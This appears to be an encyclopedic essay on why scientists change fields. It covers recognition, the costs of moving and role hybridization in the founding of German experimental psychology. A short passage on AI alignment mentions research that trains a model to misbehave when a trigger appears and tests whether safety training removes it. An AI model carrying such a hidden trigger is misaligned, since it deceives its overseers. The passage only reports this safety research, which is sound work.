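# Sociological theories of why scientists change fields and how new fields form

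## What a scientific specialty is and how sociologists came to study it

Sociologists of science study who does research, how researchers gain standing with one another, and how they divide into groups. Since the 1960s, some have studied how researchers move between those groups. Some researchers leave the field they trained in, as physicists did when they took up biology and helped found molecular biology. Some of the groups they join become lasting communities with their own journals, students and posts, while others break up within a few years. Sociologists have explained these outcomes by job markets, differences in prestige, networks of friends and correspondents, and organised campaigns for new ideas. They based most of these explanations on historical cases, whereas research on AI alignment is a case still in progress.

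### Disciplines, specialties and research areas

A discipline is a large field with its own university departments, degrees and job market. Most universities teach psychology, for example, and the departments that award psychology degrees hire mainly people who hold them. Björn Hammarfelt, in an encyclopedia article for the International Society for Knowledge Organization, traces this circular arrangement to Stephen Turner's 2000 definition, in which people with a given degree hold the posts that confer it, and departments at different universities exchange students. Other definitions also require a discipline to be large. Physics plainly meets this requirement, but astronomy may not, since most universities have no astronomy department. Hammarfelt is wary of the requirement because nobody can say how large a discipline must be, or whether classical languages would stop being one if enough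 departments closed.

A specialty is much smaller than a discipline. Its members work on related problems, read and cite one another, and train successors, and they may all belong to one discipline or come from several. Research on eyewitness memory, for example, is a specialty. The psychologists who test how accurately witnesses remember a crime know one another's experiments and go to the same meetings, though no university has a department for the subject. Hammarfelt reports that Derek de Solla Price estimated the usual size of a specialty at about 100 authors in 1963, and that Brad Wray estimated it at 250 to 600 in 2010.

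"Research area" is the loosest of the three terms and means only a subject that people work on. Urban living, one of Hammarfelt's examples, is a research area. Architects, economists and epidemiologists all study life in cities, and many of them will never read a word the others write. (The older literature can confuse a reader here, because sociologists in the 1960s and 1970s often wrote "research area" when they meant the community of people.)

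The specialty usually matters most in a scientist's daily work. *Disciplines, specialties, professions and discourses in knowledge organization (KO)* quotes a 1992 definition by Diana Crane and Henry Small, in which a discipline is "a cluster of specialties" and the specialty is the main source of academic recognition.

### Recognition, and the risk of leaving

Recognition matters because scientists can own very little else. They expect one another to publish what they find, and once a result is in print anybody may use it, though the finder keeps the credit. The textbook chapter *The social structure of science* quotes Jonathan and Stephen Cole's 1973 conclusion that recognition is the only legitimate way to acquire property in science. Robert Merton, the American sociologist who did most to establish the subject, had used the same idea in 1957 to explain why otherwise modest scientists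 fought bitterly over who had discovered something first.

Warren Hagstrom's *The Scientific Community* (1965) developed this into a theory of exchange. Journals do not normally pay researchers for their papers, and Hagstrom compared a paper to a gift that gives colleagues information and earns the author recognition in return. Only people who understand the work can give recognition worth having. A researcher who wants it therefore has a reason to choose problems those people consider important and to use methods they trust. On Hagstrom's account, this is how a scientific community gets its members to conform without the power to give them orders.

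In a dissertation on scientists and their employers, Worth Summers described two exchanges. Scientists give colleagues information in return for recognition, and they give their employer compliance in return for organisational rewards, such as salaries and laboratories. The exchanges affect each other because universities hire and promote partly on a candidate's reputation outside the university, and funding bodies ask other specialists to judge applications. Reputation therefore helps scientists get the resources to do work that adds to their reputation.

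Some sociologists thought this made science look too much like a market. Karin Knorr-Cetina, in *New developments in science studies*, reviewed the first studies by observers who had spent long periods watching scientists work in laboratories. The observers found that research was opportunistic and depended on local circumstances, and they questioned both the economic comparison and the idea of a scientific community. Their objection is a useful warning against treating every choice of topic as a calculation, but it weakens less the narrower point that a scientist's standing depends on the judgement of particular people.

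A scientist who changes field leaves many of those people behind. Dietmar Braun (2012), in *Why do Scientists Migrate*, sorts the costs of moving into three kinds. Cognitive costs are the time it takes to learn new concepts and methods, social costs come from losing old contacts and having to find new ones, and material costs come from equipment and the effort of obtaining it. The cognitive and social costs rise with the distance between the fields. Jacobs (2013), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, describes a view he attributes to Campbell, in which each discipline ranks its topics and ambitious scholars crowd into the central ones and neglect those near the edges.

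*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. Of the applicants, 38.5% sought a place outside the subject of their last degree. Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, a move of average distance between the old and new subjects went with a chance of admission 0.80 percentage points lower, against a base rate of 15.0%. This relative fall of 5.3% is about what an applicant would lose by having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower. Among students who enrolled, the average changer's rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7% lower, with no gain in publications or citations.

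These applicants had hardly any scientific reputation to lose, so the loss of accumulated recognition cannot fully explain the admission penalty. Missing coursework and admissions committees' doubts about whether an outsider will finish probably matter too. A letter from a recommender in the new field seemed to remove roughly three quarters of the penalty, though the difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure. If the difference is real, it fits Hagstrom's picture fairly well, because applicants without such a letter lacked a supporter whose judgment the new community trusted.

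Staying in the same area also carries risks. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the field's turn to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which began in 2012 when a network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition. Researchers who stayed close to their earlier topics tended to publish more, but after the change their work had less impact as measured by citations. Those with successful records adapted more slowly. *Become a better you* (2021) found a related pattern across careers: the further scientists moved from their earlier subject, the more the impact of their later papers tended to exceed that of their earlier ones. However, that comparison leaves out anyone who moved and then stopped publishing. Together, the studies suggest that changing fields usually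 sets scientists back at first, and that the setback is easiest to justify when expertise in the old field is losing its value.

### Why sociologists turned to small communities

Merton's account of recognition applied to science in general. Diana Crane recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989) that the push to study small groups of scientists came largely from outside sociology, particularly from Thomas Kuhn and Price. Both had earned doctorates in physics before becoming historians of science.

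Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described most research as work within a paradigm, a set of shared theories together with model solutions that students learn to imitate. When too many results fail to fit, the community may abandon its paradigm for another. This made the community central to the growth of knowledge, but the definitions were circular because a paradigm was what the members of a community shared, and a community consisted of people who shared a paradigm. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn proposed first identifying the community through sociological study of who trained together, read the same literature and exchanged drafts, and only then asking what its members had in common.

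Price came to the same small groups by counting publications. Scientific publication had grown exponentially since 1660, and *Towards a Science of Science* (1966) concluded from Price's measurements that this trend could not continue unchanged for much longer. Price argued that because there were far more papers than anyone could read, active researchers relied on informal circles of colleagues, for which he revived the old name "invisible colleges".

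Price also recruited people to study them. Crane describes attending a small conference in his office at Yale University with Susan Crawford, Nicholas Mullins and Gerald Zaltman, when all four were beginning work on the subject. They first asked whether scientists talked to one another about their research and formed meaningful social groups, or only read each other's papers without meeting. The early studies did find networks of personal contact, and Crane's *Invisible Colleges* (1972) built a general model of how such networks develop. Crane acknowledged that the model was highly speculative. It dealt with change over time, but the studies behind it had observed their subjects at a single moment.

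Many more studies followed. In *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, Chubin (1985) reviewed the literature from 1972 to 1981 and complained that it was incoherent and fragmented. This may have been partly because researchers were trying to answer two different questions at once.

### Why people move, and why a group lasts

A survey taken at one moment can show who belongs to a group, but not why they joined or whether the group will still exist in twenty years. The reasons people join may differ from the reasons the group lasts.

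Suppose a bad flood makes river ice an urgent subject, and twenty physicists drop their work to study how it breaks up. They publish in the physics journals they already know, take no students in the new subject, and return to their old work when the flood funding runs out. These physicists migrated without forming a specialty. Now suppose that in another country twenty hydrologists have studied river ice for their whole careers, each alone at a separate institute. They form a specialty without changing subject when they begin to meet every year, start a journal, and train doctoral students whom the other institutes hire.

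To explain the physicists one needs to know what each stood to gain or lose. Braun puts that choice into a formula. Let U(old) and U(new) be what each field offers a scientist in reputation and employment. Multiply each by a number between 0 and 1, m for the old field and n for the new, which expresses how well the field's methods answer the questions the scientist cares about. If C is the cost of moving and p the probability that the new field becomes established, the scientist moves when

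n × U(new) − m × U(old) > C / p.

Suppose staying is worth 10, a successful new field would be worth 16, and moving loses the scientist 2. The gain on the left is 6. With even odds of success, the right-hand side is 4 and the move makes sense. With a one in four chance, it is 8 and the scientist stays, even though success would still be worth 16. The formula probably overstates the case for moving, because it assumes that someone whose new field fails gets back everything the old field offered, minus the 2 lost in moving. A researcher who has been away for five years may find that their old post is gone.

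The term p links the two questions, and no single scientist controls it. It depends on whether established disciplines resist the newcomers and whether funders support them. Other terms also change as people arrive. The first to come have the best chance of making a name but the worst chance of finding a job. Later arrivals find more posts and a network to join, but also more competitors. Braun therefore treats migration as a problem of collective action, in which a move may make sense only if many others come too.

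A large inflow of people can start a group, but to last, the group has to replace those who leave, which requires students and jobs for them. Braun presents psychoanalysis as a failed case, citing hostile university disciplines, poor job prospects, long training and doubtful results. But from 1920 onwards, psychoanalysts trained successors in their own institutes and supported themselves by treating patients, so their community survived for generations despite its weak position in universities. Hammarfelt reports Stephen Toulmin's argument that a discipline's institutions can also keep it alive through a crisis in its theories until new theories are ready.

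### AI alignment as a present-day case

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and AI safety is the wider field that contains it. Leonard Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, distinguishes technical alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the intended goals, from the ethical problem of choosing the right goals. In one common technique, people rank a language model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Researchers also test where such methods fail. For instance, they train a model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears, then check whether standard safety training removes the behaviour, which it sometimes does not. Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term borrowed from Kuhn, to mean that it lacks agreed theories and methods.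 Dung thinks that at least some of the experimental work already has the marks of a scientific field, since its researchers study a distinctive set of techniques and build on each other's results. Alignment researchers come from computer science, mathematics, physics, philosophy and other disciplines, and they work in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, non-profit organisations, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and universities. The concept of a specialty fits this range of employers awkwardly, because sociologists developed it mainly by studying academic scientists. Critics had raised this problem by the time of *Scientific Specialties and Technical Systems* (1984), which took up their call to include non-scientists and research outside universities, and used nuclear waste and solar power as its cases.

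## Role hybridization and the founding of experimental psychology

Experimental psychologists study perception, memory and other mental processes under controlled conditions. Their field took shape in German universities in the last third of the nineteenth century, although people in several countries were already working on similar questions. In *Social Factors in the Origins of a New Science*, Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins (1966) tried to explain why this happened in Germany. On their account, German physiologists had a reason to move into philosophy and, once there, a reason not to become ordinary philosophers. This led to a new kind of career, which attracted students who kept the field going after its founders retired.

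### Why good ideas were not enough

Price and others had found that the growth of a science tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Work on a subject comes and goes for a long time, then increases quickly, and eventually levels off. Ben-David and Collins found the long early period puzzling, because if ideas simply produced more ideas, rapid growth should start with the first good one.

Ben-David and Collins accepted that an early idea can come to nothing either because it had no potential or because nobody passed it on and used it, but they complained that historians usually consider only the quality of the idea. Historians who know the outcome can always find a flaw in an idea that came to nothing or a hidden strength in an unpromising one that succeeded.

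Their own argument has four premises:

- The ideas needed to start a discipline are usually available for a long time beforehand, and in several places.
- Only some of these possible starting points lead to further growth.
- Growth begins where people see in an idea the chance of a new intellectual identity, and above all a new kind of job, as well as finding it interesting.
- Sociologists can identify the conditions that create this interest, and might eventually use them to predict new disciplines.

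The ideas almost certainly existed early. According to *Psychology Old and New*, the study of mind was an established subject in Britain, Germany, France and the United States throughout the nineteenth century. René Descartes had looked for the bodily causes of mental functions more than two centuries before the first psychological laboratory opened.

To find when growth began, Ben-David and Collins counted the works on experimental and physiological psychology in a bibliography published in 1905. It listed books, reviews and discussions of theory and method, and left out many reports of single experiments.

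| Decade | Germany | France | Britain | United States | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1857–66 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| 1867–76 | 38 | 11 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 69 |
| 1877–86 | 57 | 22 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 117 |
| 1887–96 | 84 | 50 | 13 | 78 | 21 | 246 |

They dated the start of the acceleration to about 1870 and rapid growth to about 1890. Germany led throughout, so it was the place to look for a new role.

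### What makes a role hybrid

A role is a recognised kind of job with its own duties, standards and career, such as professor of physiology. Someone who changes role, for instance by changing disciplines, faces conflicting expectations for at least a short time. Most people can resolve the conflict by dropping the habits of the old role, adopting those of the new one, and no longer looking to their former colleagues for approval. But people who come from a more respected group may want to remain part of it. They can instead apply the methods of the old role to the subject matter of the new one, to try to create a role that did not exist before. Ben-David and Collins called this role hybridization.

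Ben-David had developed the concept in his earlier work on medical innovators, *Roles and Innovations in Medicine* (1960). The 1966 paper uses two medical examples. Sigmund Freud left scientific research for medical practice, which had lower standing, and tried to keep his status as a scientist by turning the treatment of patients into a kind of research. Louis Pasteur kept his theoretical interests when he began studying wine fermentation, and the result was bacteriology.

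Role hybridization is likely only if posts are easier to get in the discipline scientists enter than in the one they leave, since otherwise few will move. The discipline they enter must also have lower standing, or they will have little reason to keep their old methods. By standing, Ben-David and Collins meant both a discipline's social prestige and whether scientists, judging by their own intellectual standards, thought it could make progress.

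The theory does not predict which individuals will become hybrids, and many people who move will conform to their new discipline. But a discipline that receives migrants from a more respected one should be more likely to produce fundamental innovations than a discipline that receives no migrants or receives them from less respected ones.

A single innovator would rarely be enough, because a new role needs people to fill it. Ben-David and Collins thought the same difference in standing would help recruit them. Young philosophers who had never studied physiology could borrow its methods to win recognition, and students who had not yet chosen a subject could see where the prestige and jobs were.

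Idea hybridization means only that someone combines ideas from different fields. Gustav Fechner, a retired physicist, did this in the 1850s. Ernst Weber had found that the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus. For example, someone who can just tell 100 grams from 103 can just tell 200 grams from 206. Fechner took up these experiments to find mathematical laws connecting sensations with physical stimuli. He hoped the laws would prove that mind and matter were two sides of a single whole. His work gave later psychologists a method, but he trained no school of followers and did not change what a professor of philosophy was supposed to do.

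The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz provides a different contrast. He ran experiments on the senses and the nervous system that a later reader might well call psychology, and he led the scientists who thought such work made speculative philosophy obsolete. But he did this work as a physiologist, in a discipline that already respected it, so he did not need a new role.

### Forerunners, founders and followers

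To find where the role first appeared, Ben-David and Collins took names from five histories of psychology and traced who had studied under whom or worked as whose assistant. They counted people as scientific psychologists only if they did empirical work on the mind, had no other settled scientific identity, and belonged to an active group. This excluded philosophers who recommended experiments without doing any, and physiologists and psychiatrists who kept those identities.

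Ben-David and Collins then sorted people into forerunners, founders and followers by their teachers and students. Forerunners did relevant work but had no students who became psychologists. Their example is the English scientist Francis Galton, who also worked on geography, photography and statistics and left no school of psychology. Founders had not trained under a psychologist but had students who became psychologists, and those students were followers. Ben-David and Collins admitted that the rule could miss influence that passed through books or conversation, but they used it because a line of teachers and students is fairly good evidence that a group can reproduce itself.

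Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins's German sample, which included Austria and the German-speaking universities of Switzerland and central Europe, had 32 people. Five were founders: Wilhelm Wundt, Franz Brentano, Georg Elias Müller, Carl Stumpf and Hermann Ebbinghaus. They found nine psychologists in Britain, most of whom drew on Wundt or Müller. Of 37 Americans, only William James had no predecessor in the field. France had ten psychologists, three of whom (Théodule Ribot, Henri Beaunis and Pierre Janet) had started without a German teacher.

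Ben-David and Collins's classification relied more on judgement than its labels suggest. Martin Kusch (1995), in *Psychologism*, lists Stumpf among Brentano's students, which on a strict reading would make him a follower. The three independent Frenchmen came close to being founders, since each had at least one significant follower. Ben-David and Collins discounted Ribot because he remained a speculative philosopher who had made his name by reporting German work, Beaunis because he was a physiologist who opened his laboratory a decade late, and Janet because he was a psychiatrist. These reasons are plausible, but the finding that France had no founders still depends on how one interprets a few careers.

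### Wundt and the German universities

Physiology was one of the great successes of mid-nineteenth-century German science. According to figures from Awraham Zloczower's thesis on careers in the subject, German universities created 15 chairs of physiology between 1850 and 1864. By 1873 there were 19, or about one per university. Men of roughly the same age held most of them and kept them for decades. Between 1873 and 1910, physiology chairs increased only from 19 to 21, while philosophy chairs increased from 40 to 48.

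By the 1860s, meanwhile, scientists had largely stripped philosophy of its academic reputation. Early in the nineteenth century the German idealists had presented it as a super-science that could discover by reasoning what others had to find out by experiment. Chemists and then physiologists made this hard to believe. In 1845 Helmholtz and several other young scientists swore to explain living things by ordinary physical and chemical forces alone.

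Wundt worked in both disciplines. He earned his medical doctorate at Heidelberg in 1856 and began teaching physiology. Helmholtz came to Heidelberg in 1858, and Wundt worked as his assistant until the mid-1860s. When Helmholtz left for Berlin in 1871, Heidelberg passed over Wundt for the vacant chair. Ben-David and Collins say he spent 17 years as a lecturer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt* dates his promotion to associate professor to 1864. Either way, he had no chair, and German academics without one had a title but little pay.

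Wundt published his textbook of physiological psychology in 1873 and 1874. He became professor of "inductive philosophy" at Zürich in 1874, a post that Ben-David and Collins call a waiting room for the better German universities. The next year Leipzig appointed him to a major chair of philosophy, and in 1879 the university recognised his small room of equipment as a laboratory.

Ben-David and Collins concluded that Wundt had an identity crisis because he had moved into philosophy, a discipline his old chief, Helmholtz, despised. He could remain a scientist only by making philosophy scientific, so he proposed to rebuild it on experiments and loudly advertised how much this differed from other philosophers' work. Helmholtz seems to have regarded the move as a betrayal, and some accounts blame his hostility for Wundt's failure to get a post in Berlin in 1894.

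The laboratory allowed students to learn the role. Each semester its members met to hear the research topics and divided into groups, usually led by an experienced student. Each leader collected the group's results and prepared them for publication, and the institute owned the experimental records. Wundt supervised 186 dissertations at Leipzig, about a third of them on purely philosophical subjects. Of the ten experimental psychologists who held philosophy chairs at German universities in 1913, Kusch counts seven as students of Wundt or students of his students. Psychology still had no separate departments, and that year philosophers petitioned against giving philosophy chairs to experimentalists.

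Wundt's change of discipline is easier to document than his motive for founding a new one. Hatfield (2020) points out in *Wundt and "Higher Cognition"* that Wundt had called for an experimental psychology in books of 1862 and 1863, when he was still a physiologist at Heidelberg, so he did not conceive of the programme as a way out of a conflict that began in 1874. Ben-David and Collins could reply that they were explaining the role and not the idea, and that Wundt's proposal lacked people to work on it until he had a philosophy chair. That reply seems right on their premises, but it leaves the supposed identity crisis with less to explain.

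The other founders are a larger difficulty, because none of them was a physiologist. Kusch notes that Wundt was the only leading figure without a formal education in philosophy. Brentano began as an Aristotle scholar and argued in 1866 that philosophy had no true method other than that of natural science. He did no psychological experiments, though in the 1870s he asked the Austrian government for a laboratory in Vienna. Stumpf, Müller and Ebbinghaus had all met, written to or read Fechner. Ben-David and Collins explain these four by the low standing of philosophy, which gave ambitious philosophers a reason to side with the more prestigious natural sciences. This is plausible, but the four did not move to another discipline, so only Wundt's career fits the full definition of role hybridization.

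The evidence on jobs is also weaker than the paper suggests. Of those who qualified to teach in German medical faculties in the 1870s, 24.0% never rose above the rank of lecturer, compared with 13.8% in the philosophical faculties. But these figures cover whole faculties, and the philosophical faculties taught many subjects besides philosophy. Counts for the two disciplines themselves show that competition for chairs in physiology was heavy by 1900, when there were 29 people below the rank of full professor and 20 chairs. In 1873, the year before Wundt moved, physiology had only 4 people below that rank and 19 chairs, while philosophy had 37 and 40. Some physiologists may already have given up on the discipline because it had no vacancies, but the table cannot show that. Historians have since disputed whether philosophy offered better prospects.

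### France, Britain and the United States

Ben-David and Collins used the other three countries as negative cases. Their theory required philosophers and physiologists to be academics by profession, philosophy to offer better prospects than physiology, and philosophy to have the lower standing. They found that only Germany met all three conditions.

France had plenty of ideas, for a time plenty of publications, and by 1889 a chair of experimental psychology and a laboratory. But in 1892 its 15 universities had 17 chairs of philosophy and 10 of physiology, and physiology was still spreading to universities that lacked it, so physiologists had little reason to leave their field. More importantly, the French elite gave prestige to brilliant individuals and cared much less about their disciplines, so someone like Ribot could be original without needing a new role. Alfred Binet could work on law,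 insects, psychiatry, experimental psychology and educational testing without having to justify himself as a member of any one field. The Collège de France, the country's most prestigious institution, created a chair for Ribot, but its professors did research and were not expected to train successors.

The French work did not accumulate. French-language publications in psychology fell from an average of 709 a year in 1896–1900 to 376 in 1911–15, while the German figure rose from 764 to 1,356. Textbook writers abroad cited little French work even before the decline. In an American textbook of 1887, 70.0% of the references were to works in German and 7.4% to works in French. About 70% of the psychology journals founded in France between 1850 and 1950 had closed by 1950, compared with half of those in the United States.

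In Britain, a scholar did not need a university post. John Stuart Mill and Herbert Spencer, two of the country's best-known philosophers, held no academic posts, and medical men did much of the physiological research in independent hospitals. An ambitious physiologist who disliked academic philosophy could therefore make a reputation without taking over a philosopher's chair. The British case is meant to show that differences in jobs and prestige between disciplines have little effect on people whose careers do not depend on a university post.

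Before the late 1870s, the United States had hardly any academic careers of the German kind. In 1861 it had 182 colleges with an average of six teachers each. Their presidents, nine in ten of them clergymen, taught philosophy, and nobody expected the staff to do research. After the first graduate school opened in 1876, Americans who had studied in Germany brought the new psychology home. G. Stanley Hall opened a working laboratory in 1881, and Kusch reports that the country had 43 by 1900, 12 of them founded by Wundt's students. James, who had set up a small demonstration laboratory at Harvard in 1875, changed his title to professor of psychology in 1889 and back to professor of philosophy in 1897. The American case suggests that universities can adopt a role quickly even where the conditions for inventing it never existed.

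Ben-David and Collins left open why France, which had more native psychology than America, did not join the German-led field in the same way.

### What would refute the theory

Ben-David and Collins held that new scientific roles can arise in several ways, so a discipline founded without migrants from other fields would not refute role hybridization. They also made no predictions about individuals, so their theory is consistent with a physiologist entering philosophy and becoming a conventional philosopher.

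They did commit themselves on the conditions for the new role, which they thought unlikely to have appeared if philosophy had matched physiology in standing, or if competition for posts had been as intense in philosophy as in physiology. Records showing that physiologists of Wundt's generation could get chairs as easily as philosophers would therefore seriously damage their explanation of the German case. The general theory would be in doubt if another country had met all the conditions and had the necessary ideas, but produced no new role over several decades. It would also be in doubt if experimental psychologists had trained successive generations in a country where none of the conditions held and nobody had imported the role.

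Their broader claim that a new identity can precede and cause growth depends on the dates. German publications more than doubled between 1857–66 and 1867–76, from 16 to 38, then rose by about half in each of the next two decades. Wundt got a philosophy chair only in 1874 and a recognised laboratory only in 1879, so at least part of the sharpest German increase probably came before the role was secure. The numbers are small, and the 1905 bibliography they come from may over-represent work that later psychologists still valued. Even so, they are more consistent with a role that sustained existing growth than with one that started it. The American figures fit the theory better, since publications rose from 9 to 78 in the decade after Hall opened his laboratory.

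One positive case and three negative ones also allow other explanations. Germany had 20 universities and 44 philosophy chairs in 1890. France had 15 universities and 17 chairs two years later, and Britain had 10 universities and 13 chairs. Germany's larger system may simply have had more room for a philosopher who wanted a laboratory.

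## How the German evidence tests role hybridization

Ben-David and Collins thought that scientists of Wundt's generation moved into philosophy because it had more openings for them than physiology. The newcomers did very well by one measure, the number of full professorships in philosophy that went to experimental psychologists, which Kusch reports in *Psychologism, History of*.

| Year | All full chairs of philosophy | Experimental psychologists | Other philosophers |
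|---|---|---|---|
| 1892 | 39 | 3 | 36 |
| 1900 | 42 | 6 | 36 |
| 1913 | 44 | 10 | 34 |

The experimentalists' share rose from 7.7% to 22.7% in 21 years. Philosophy gained five chairs in that time and the experimentalists gained seven, so the other philosophers ended with two fewer than they had started with. (Ben-David and Collins counted 44 chairs as early as 1890, so the two counts probably followed different rules.)

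Careers looked much worse lower down. Mitchell Ash's *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980) reports what became of the 17 assistants who had worked for Wundt by 1909. Five taught at Leipzig itself, four taught abroad, and only three got permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. The remaining five apparently left psychology. Wundt also supervised the Habilitation, the major piece of research that German academics complete after the doctorate, of 13 scholars. They did slightly better, with six finding posts elsewhere in Germany. In Berlin, Stumpf's institute produced 11 psychologists in 27 years. Friedrich Schumann worked as an assistant for nearly twenty years, first in Göttingen and then in Berlin, and for much of that time he needed a stipend on top of his salary.

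Ash's figures are compatible with the chair counts. A field with ten chairs has few openings, and a few successful students can fill most of them, as Wundt's students and their students did. But the figures weaken the claim that good job prospects drew recruits to the new role.

### Jobs in philosophy

The historian Dorothy Ross disputed the job-market premise in 1967, a year after Ben-David and Collins published it, and Ash later agreed with her. According to Kusch, they objected that philosophy was itself highly competitive, and that people often took up the new psychology because competence in a scientific specialty gave them an advantage in philosophy.

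Ross and Ash almost reverse the original explanation, which described physiologists looking for easier posts. They describe people who are already in philosophy, or want to be, and are looking for a way to stand out. If two candidates for a chair can both lecture on Kant and logic, but only one can also run a laboratory, that candidate has an advantage, which matters more as the number of candidates grows.

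The 1873 counts of posts support Ross, and none of the founders except Wundt had a career in physiology to abandon. Ash thought it "most doubtful" that the role-hybridization interpretation applied to anyone except Wundt, which seems right as far as jobs are concerned.

Ross's explanation still needs the other half of the theory, the difference in standing between philosophy and the natural sciences, because a laboratory helps a candidate only if the people making the appointment respect laboratory science. Her objection therefore applies at most to the difference in job prospects.

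### Wundt's reasons

Ash also endorsed Kurt Danziger's 1979 critique, which argued that other factors contributed to Wundt's decision to change fields. Wundt had some intellectual reasons for the move. In his 1863 book, he had already written that the few independent philosophical studies of the time belonged mainly to psychology. Leipzig also suited him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its philosophy department was dominated by followers of Johann Friedrich Herbart, who had tried to make psychology mathematical, and Wundt could build on the work Fechner and Weber had done there.

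Ben-David and Collins can accept all of this, since Wundt had held the interest for more than a decade and it does not explain why he moved when he did. He probably had both intellectual and career reasons, so it is hard to say how much the job market contributed, even in the case that best supports the theory.

Ash also objected to Ben-David's 1971 claim that the psychologists meant to revolutionise philosophy, saying that Ben-David had offered no evidence of such intentions. Kusch has since supplied some. Wundt called the journal that published his laboratory's results *Philosophische Studien* (Philosophical Studies), and later admitted that he had chosen the title as a battle cry, to claim a place for the new psychology within philosophy. An early reviewer doubted that the experiments had any philosophical interest and suggested "physiological studies" instead. But Wundt had also wanted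 the title to make clear that experimental psychology was distinct from physiology, which is slightly at odds with the claim that he was struggling to keep his old scientific identity.

Kusch accepts the corrections about the job market but keeps the idea of a hybrid role. In his view, Wundt and the other founders practised, or at least recommended, a philosophy with no sharp boundary with natural science. Both supporters and opponents treated them as hybrids, so the role was real to the people involved, whatever had brought the founders to it. This is a good reply, but it keeps Ben-David and Collins's description of the role while giving up part of their explanation, which relied on job prospects to show why the role appeared in Germany.

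### Role purification

A growing number of "pure" philosophers opposed the hybrids and thought it harmful to treat experimental psychology as part of philosophy. They included Wilhelm Dilthey, Edmund Husserl (the founder of phenomenology) and the neo-Kantians, who were reviving and revising Kant's philosophy. Kusch calls their campaign role purification because they wanted to restore a role of philosopher that did not include experiments.

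They relied heavily on the charge of psychologism, which means using psychological ideas where they do not belong. The main example was logic. Wundt argued that logic tells people how they ought to think and must therefore rest on the science of how they do think. Husserl answered in 1900 that the laws of logic cannot be psychological, because they are exact and certain, whereas psychological laws come from observation and so are vague and only probable. According to Kusch's encyclopedia entry on the controversy, Moritz Schlick objected in 1910 that this argument assumes its conclusion, since if the laws of logic are psychological, then some psychological laws are exact.

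Critics accused more than 130 philosophers of psychologism, most often around the time when the quarrel over chairs was at its worst. Kusch concludes that refuting psychologism and keeping experimentalists out of philosophy chairs were a single project for the pure philosophers. They treated mathematicians in much the same way, which supports his conclusion. The neo-Kantian Heinrich Rickert praised the mathematician Gottlob Frege for attacking psychologism, then warned that mathematical logic had become the greatest threat to the independence of logic.

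Mulligan (1995), in *Psychologism And Its History Revalued*, points out that Kusch's method does not allow him to explain an argument's success by saying that it was a good argument. Mulligan thinks that Husserl and other students of Brentano understood logic, and that most of their enemies did not. Some readers may simply have found Husserl convincing. But an argument about the nature of logic does not settle who should hold a chair. Wundt accepted a version of the case against psychologism but denied that it was relevant to where psychologists should work.

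The purifiers did not oppose every psychologist either. Dilthey arranged Stumpf's appointment in Berlin, according to a letter that Ash quotes, and suspected that Wundt resented him for it.

### The petition of 1913

The quarrel reached a crisis at Marburg, where Hermann Cohen and Paul Natorp led a school of neo-Kantians. In 1908 the faculty, which covered many subjects besides philosophy, created a junior professorship and tried to give it to an experimental psychologist. The ministry of education refused for three years, saying it had meant the post for philosophy. When Cohen retired in 1912, the faculty gave his chair to an experimentalist, Erich Jaensch.

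Natorp complained in a national newspaper that the university had surrendered a philosophy chair to a science that had no more to do with philosophy than any other. He, Husserl, Rickert and three colleagues then drew up a petition, and 107 philosophers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland signed it. They sent it to every German-language university and ministry of education.

The petition's signatories called the progress of experimental psychology gratifying and said it had become an independent field that needed a scholar's full energy. They therefore asked governments to support it only through its own professorships, and to create a new chair of philosophy wherever a psychologist held the existing one. They also argued that students needed guidance on general questions about life and the world, which they would not get from someone who spent his time on experiments. The proposal offered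 psychologists independence in principle, but the signatories acknowledged that governments had not created separate chairs for them, so an experimentalist who gave up philosophy in 1913 would have had almost no chair to move to.

Wundt, who was 80, replied with a short book whose title means "Psychology Struggling for Survival". By his count, almost half of the psychological literature extended into metaphysics or the theory of knowledge. He feared that psychologists cut off from philosophy would become mere artisans who worked only on practical applications, and he predicted that they would soon complain of unemployment. He wanted the larger universities to have three chairs, one each for systematic philosophy, the history of philosophy, and psychology. He also wanted them to refuse the Habilitation to anyone who was only an experimentalist.

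His former student Karl Marbe attacked the signatories' competence. Marbe calculated that only 40.9% of full professors had signed. Of those who signed, 7% had published on modern psychology, compared with 51% of those who did not sign. The philosopher Paul Hensel replied that nobody would expect judges to sign in cuneiform if they petitioned against giving judgeships to experts on ancient Assyria.

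The psychologists disagreed about whether their subject should separate from philosophy. Ebbinghaus argued in 1907 that psychology would remain subordinate until it left philosophy. Külpe, a former student of Wundt's, thought in 1912 that nobody could master both subjects, and suggested that experimentalists look for chairs in the medical faculties. He even sympathised with philosophers who objected to an invasion by specialists. Wundt spent more of his book on Külpe than on the petition. Stumpf rejected separation because he thought psychology held the branches of philosophy together. All four men had held chairs in philosophy, so a common interest in keeping those chairs cannot explain why they disagreed.

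### How the two fields separated

The two sides were no closer in 1914, when the First World War ended the argument. According to Kusch, it ended because academics now thought it improper to attack their colleagues and because the war gave the two groups different work. Philosophers wrote and lectured on the meaning of the war and the superiority of German culture, while experimental psychologists trained and tested soldiers.

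The old arrangement did not return afterwards. Many educated Germans had turned against science and systematic knowledge, and few supported a philosophy built on experiments. Pure philosophers recovered the chairs in Bonn and Breslau (now Wrocław), and Kusch reports that the experimentalists won none of the vacant chairs. Their new posts were mostly in applied psychology. Between 1918 and 1928, nine technical universities introduced teaching and research in industrial or educational psychology. By 1931 there were six full professorships designated for psychology, most of them in technical universities and commercial academies. Marbe, who had studied how people form judgements, now designed aptitude tests for train conductors, dentists and prison guards.

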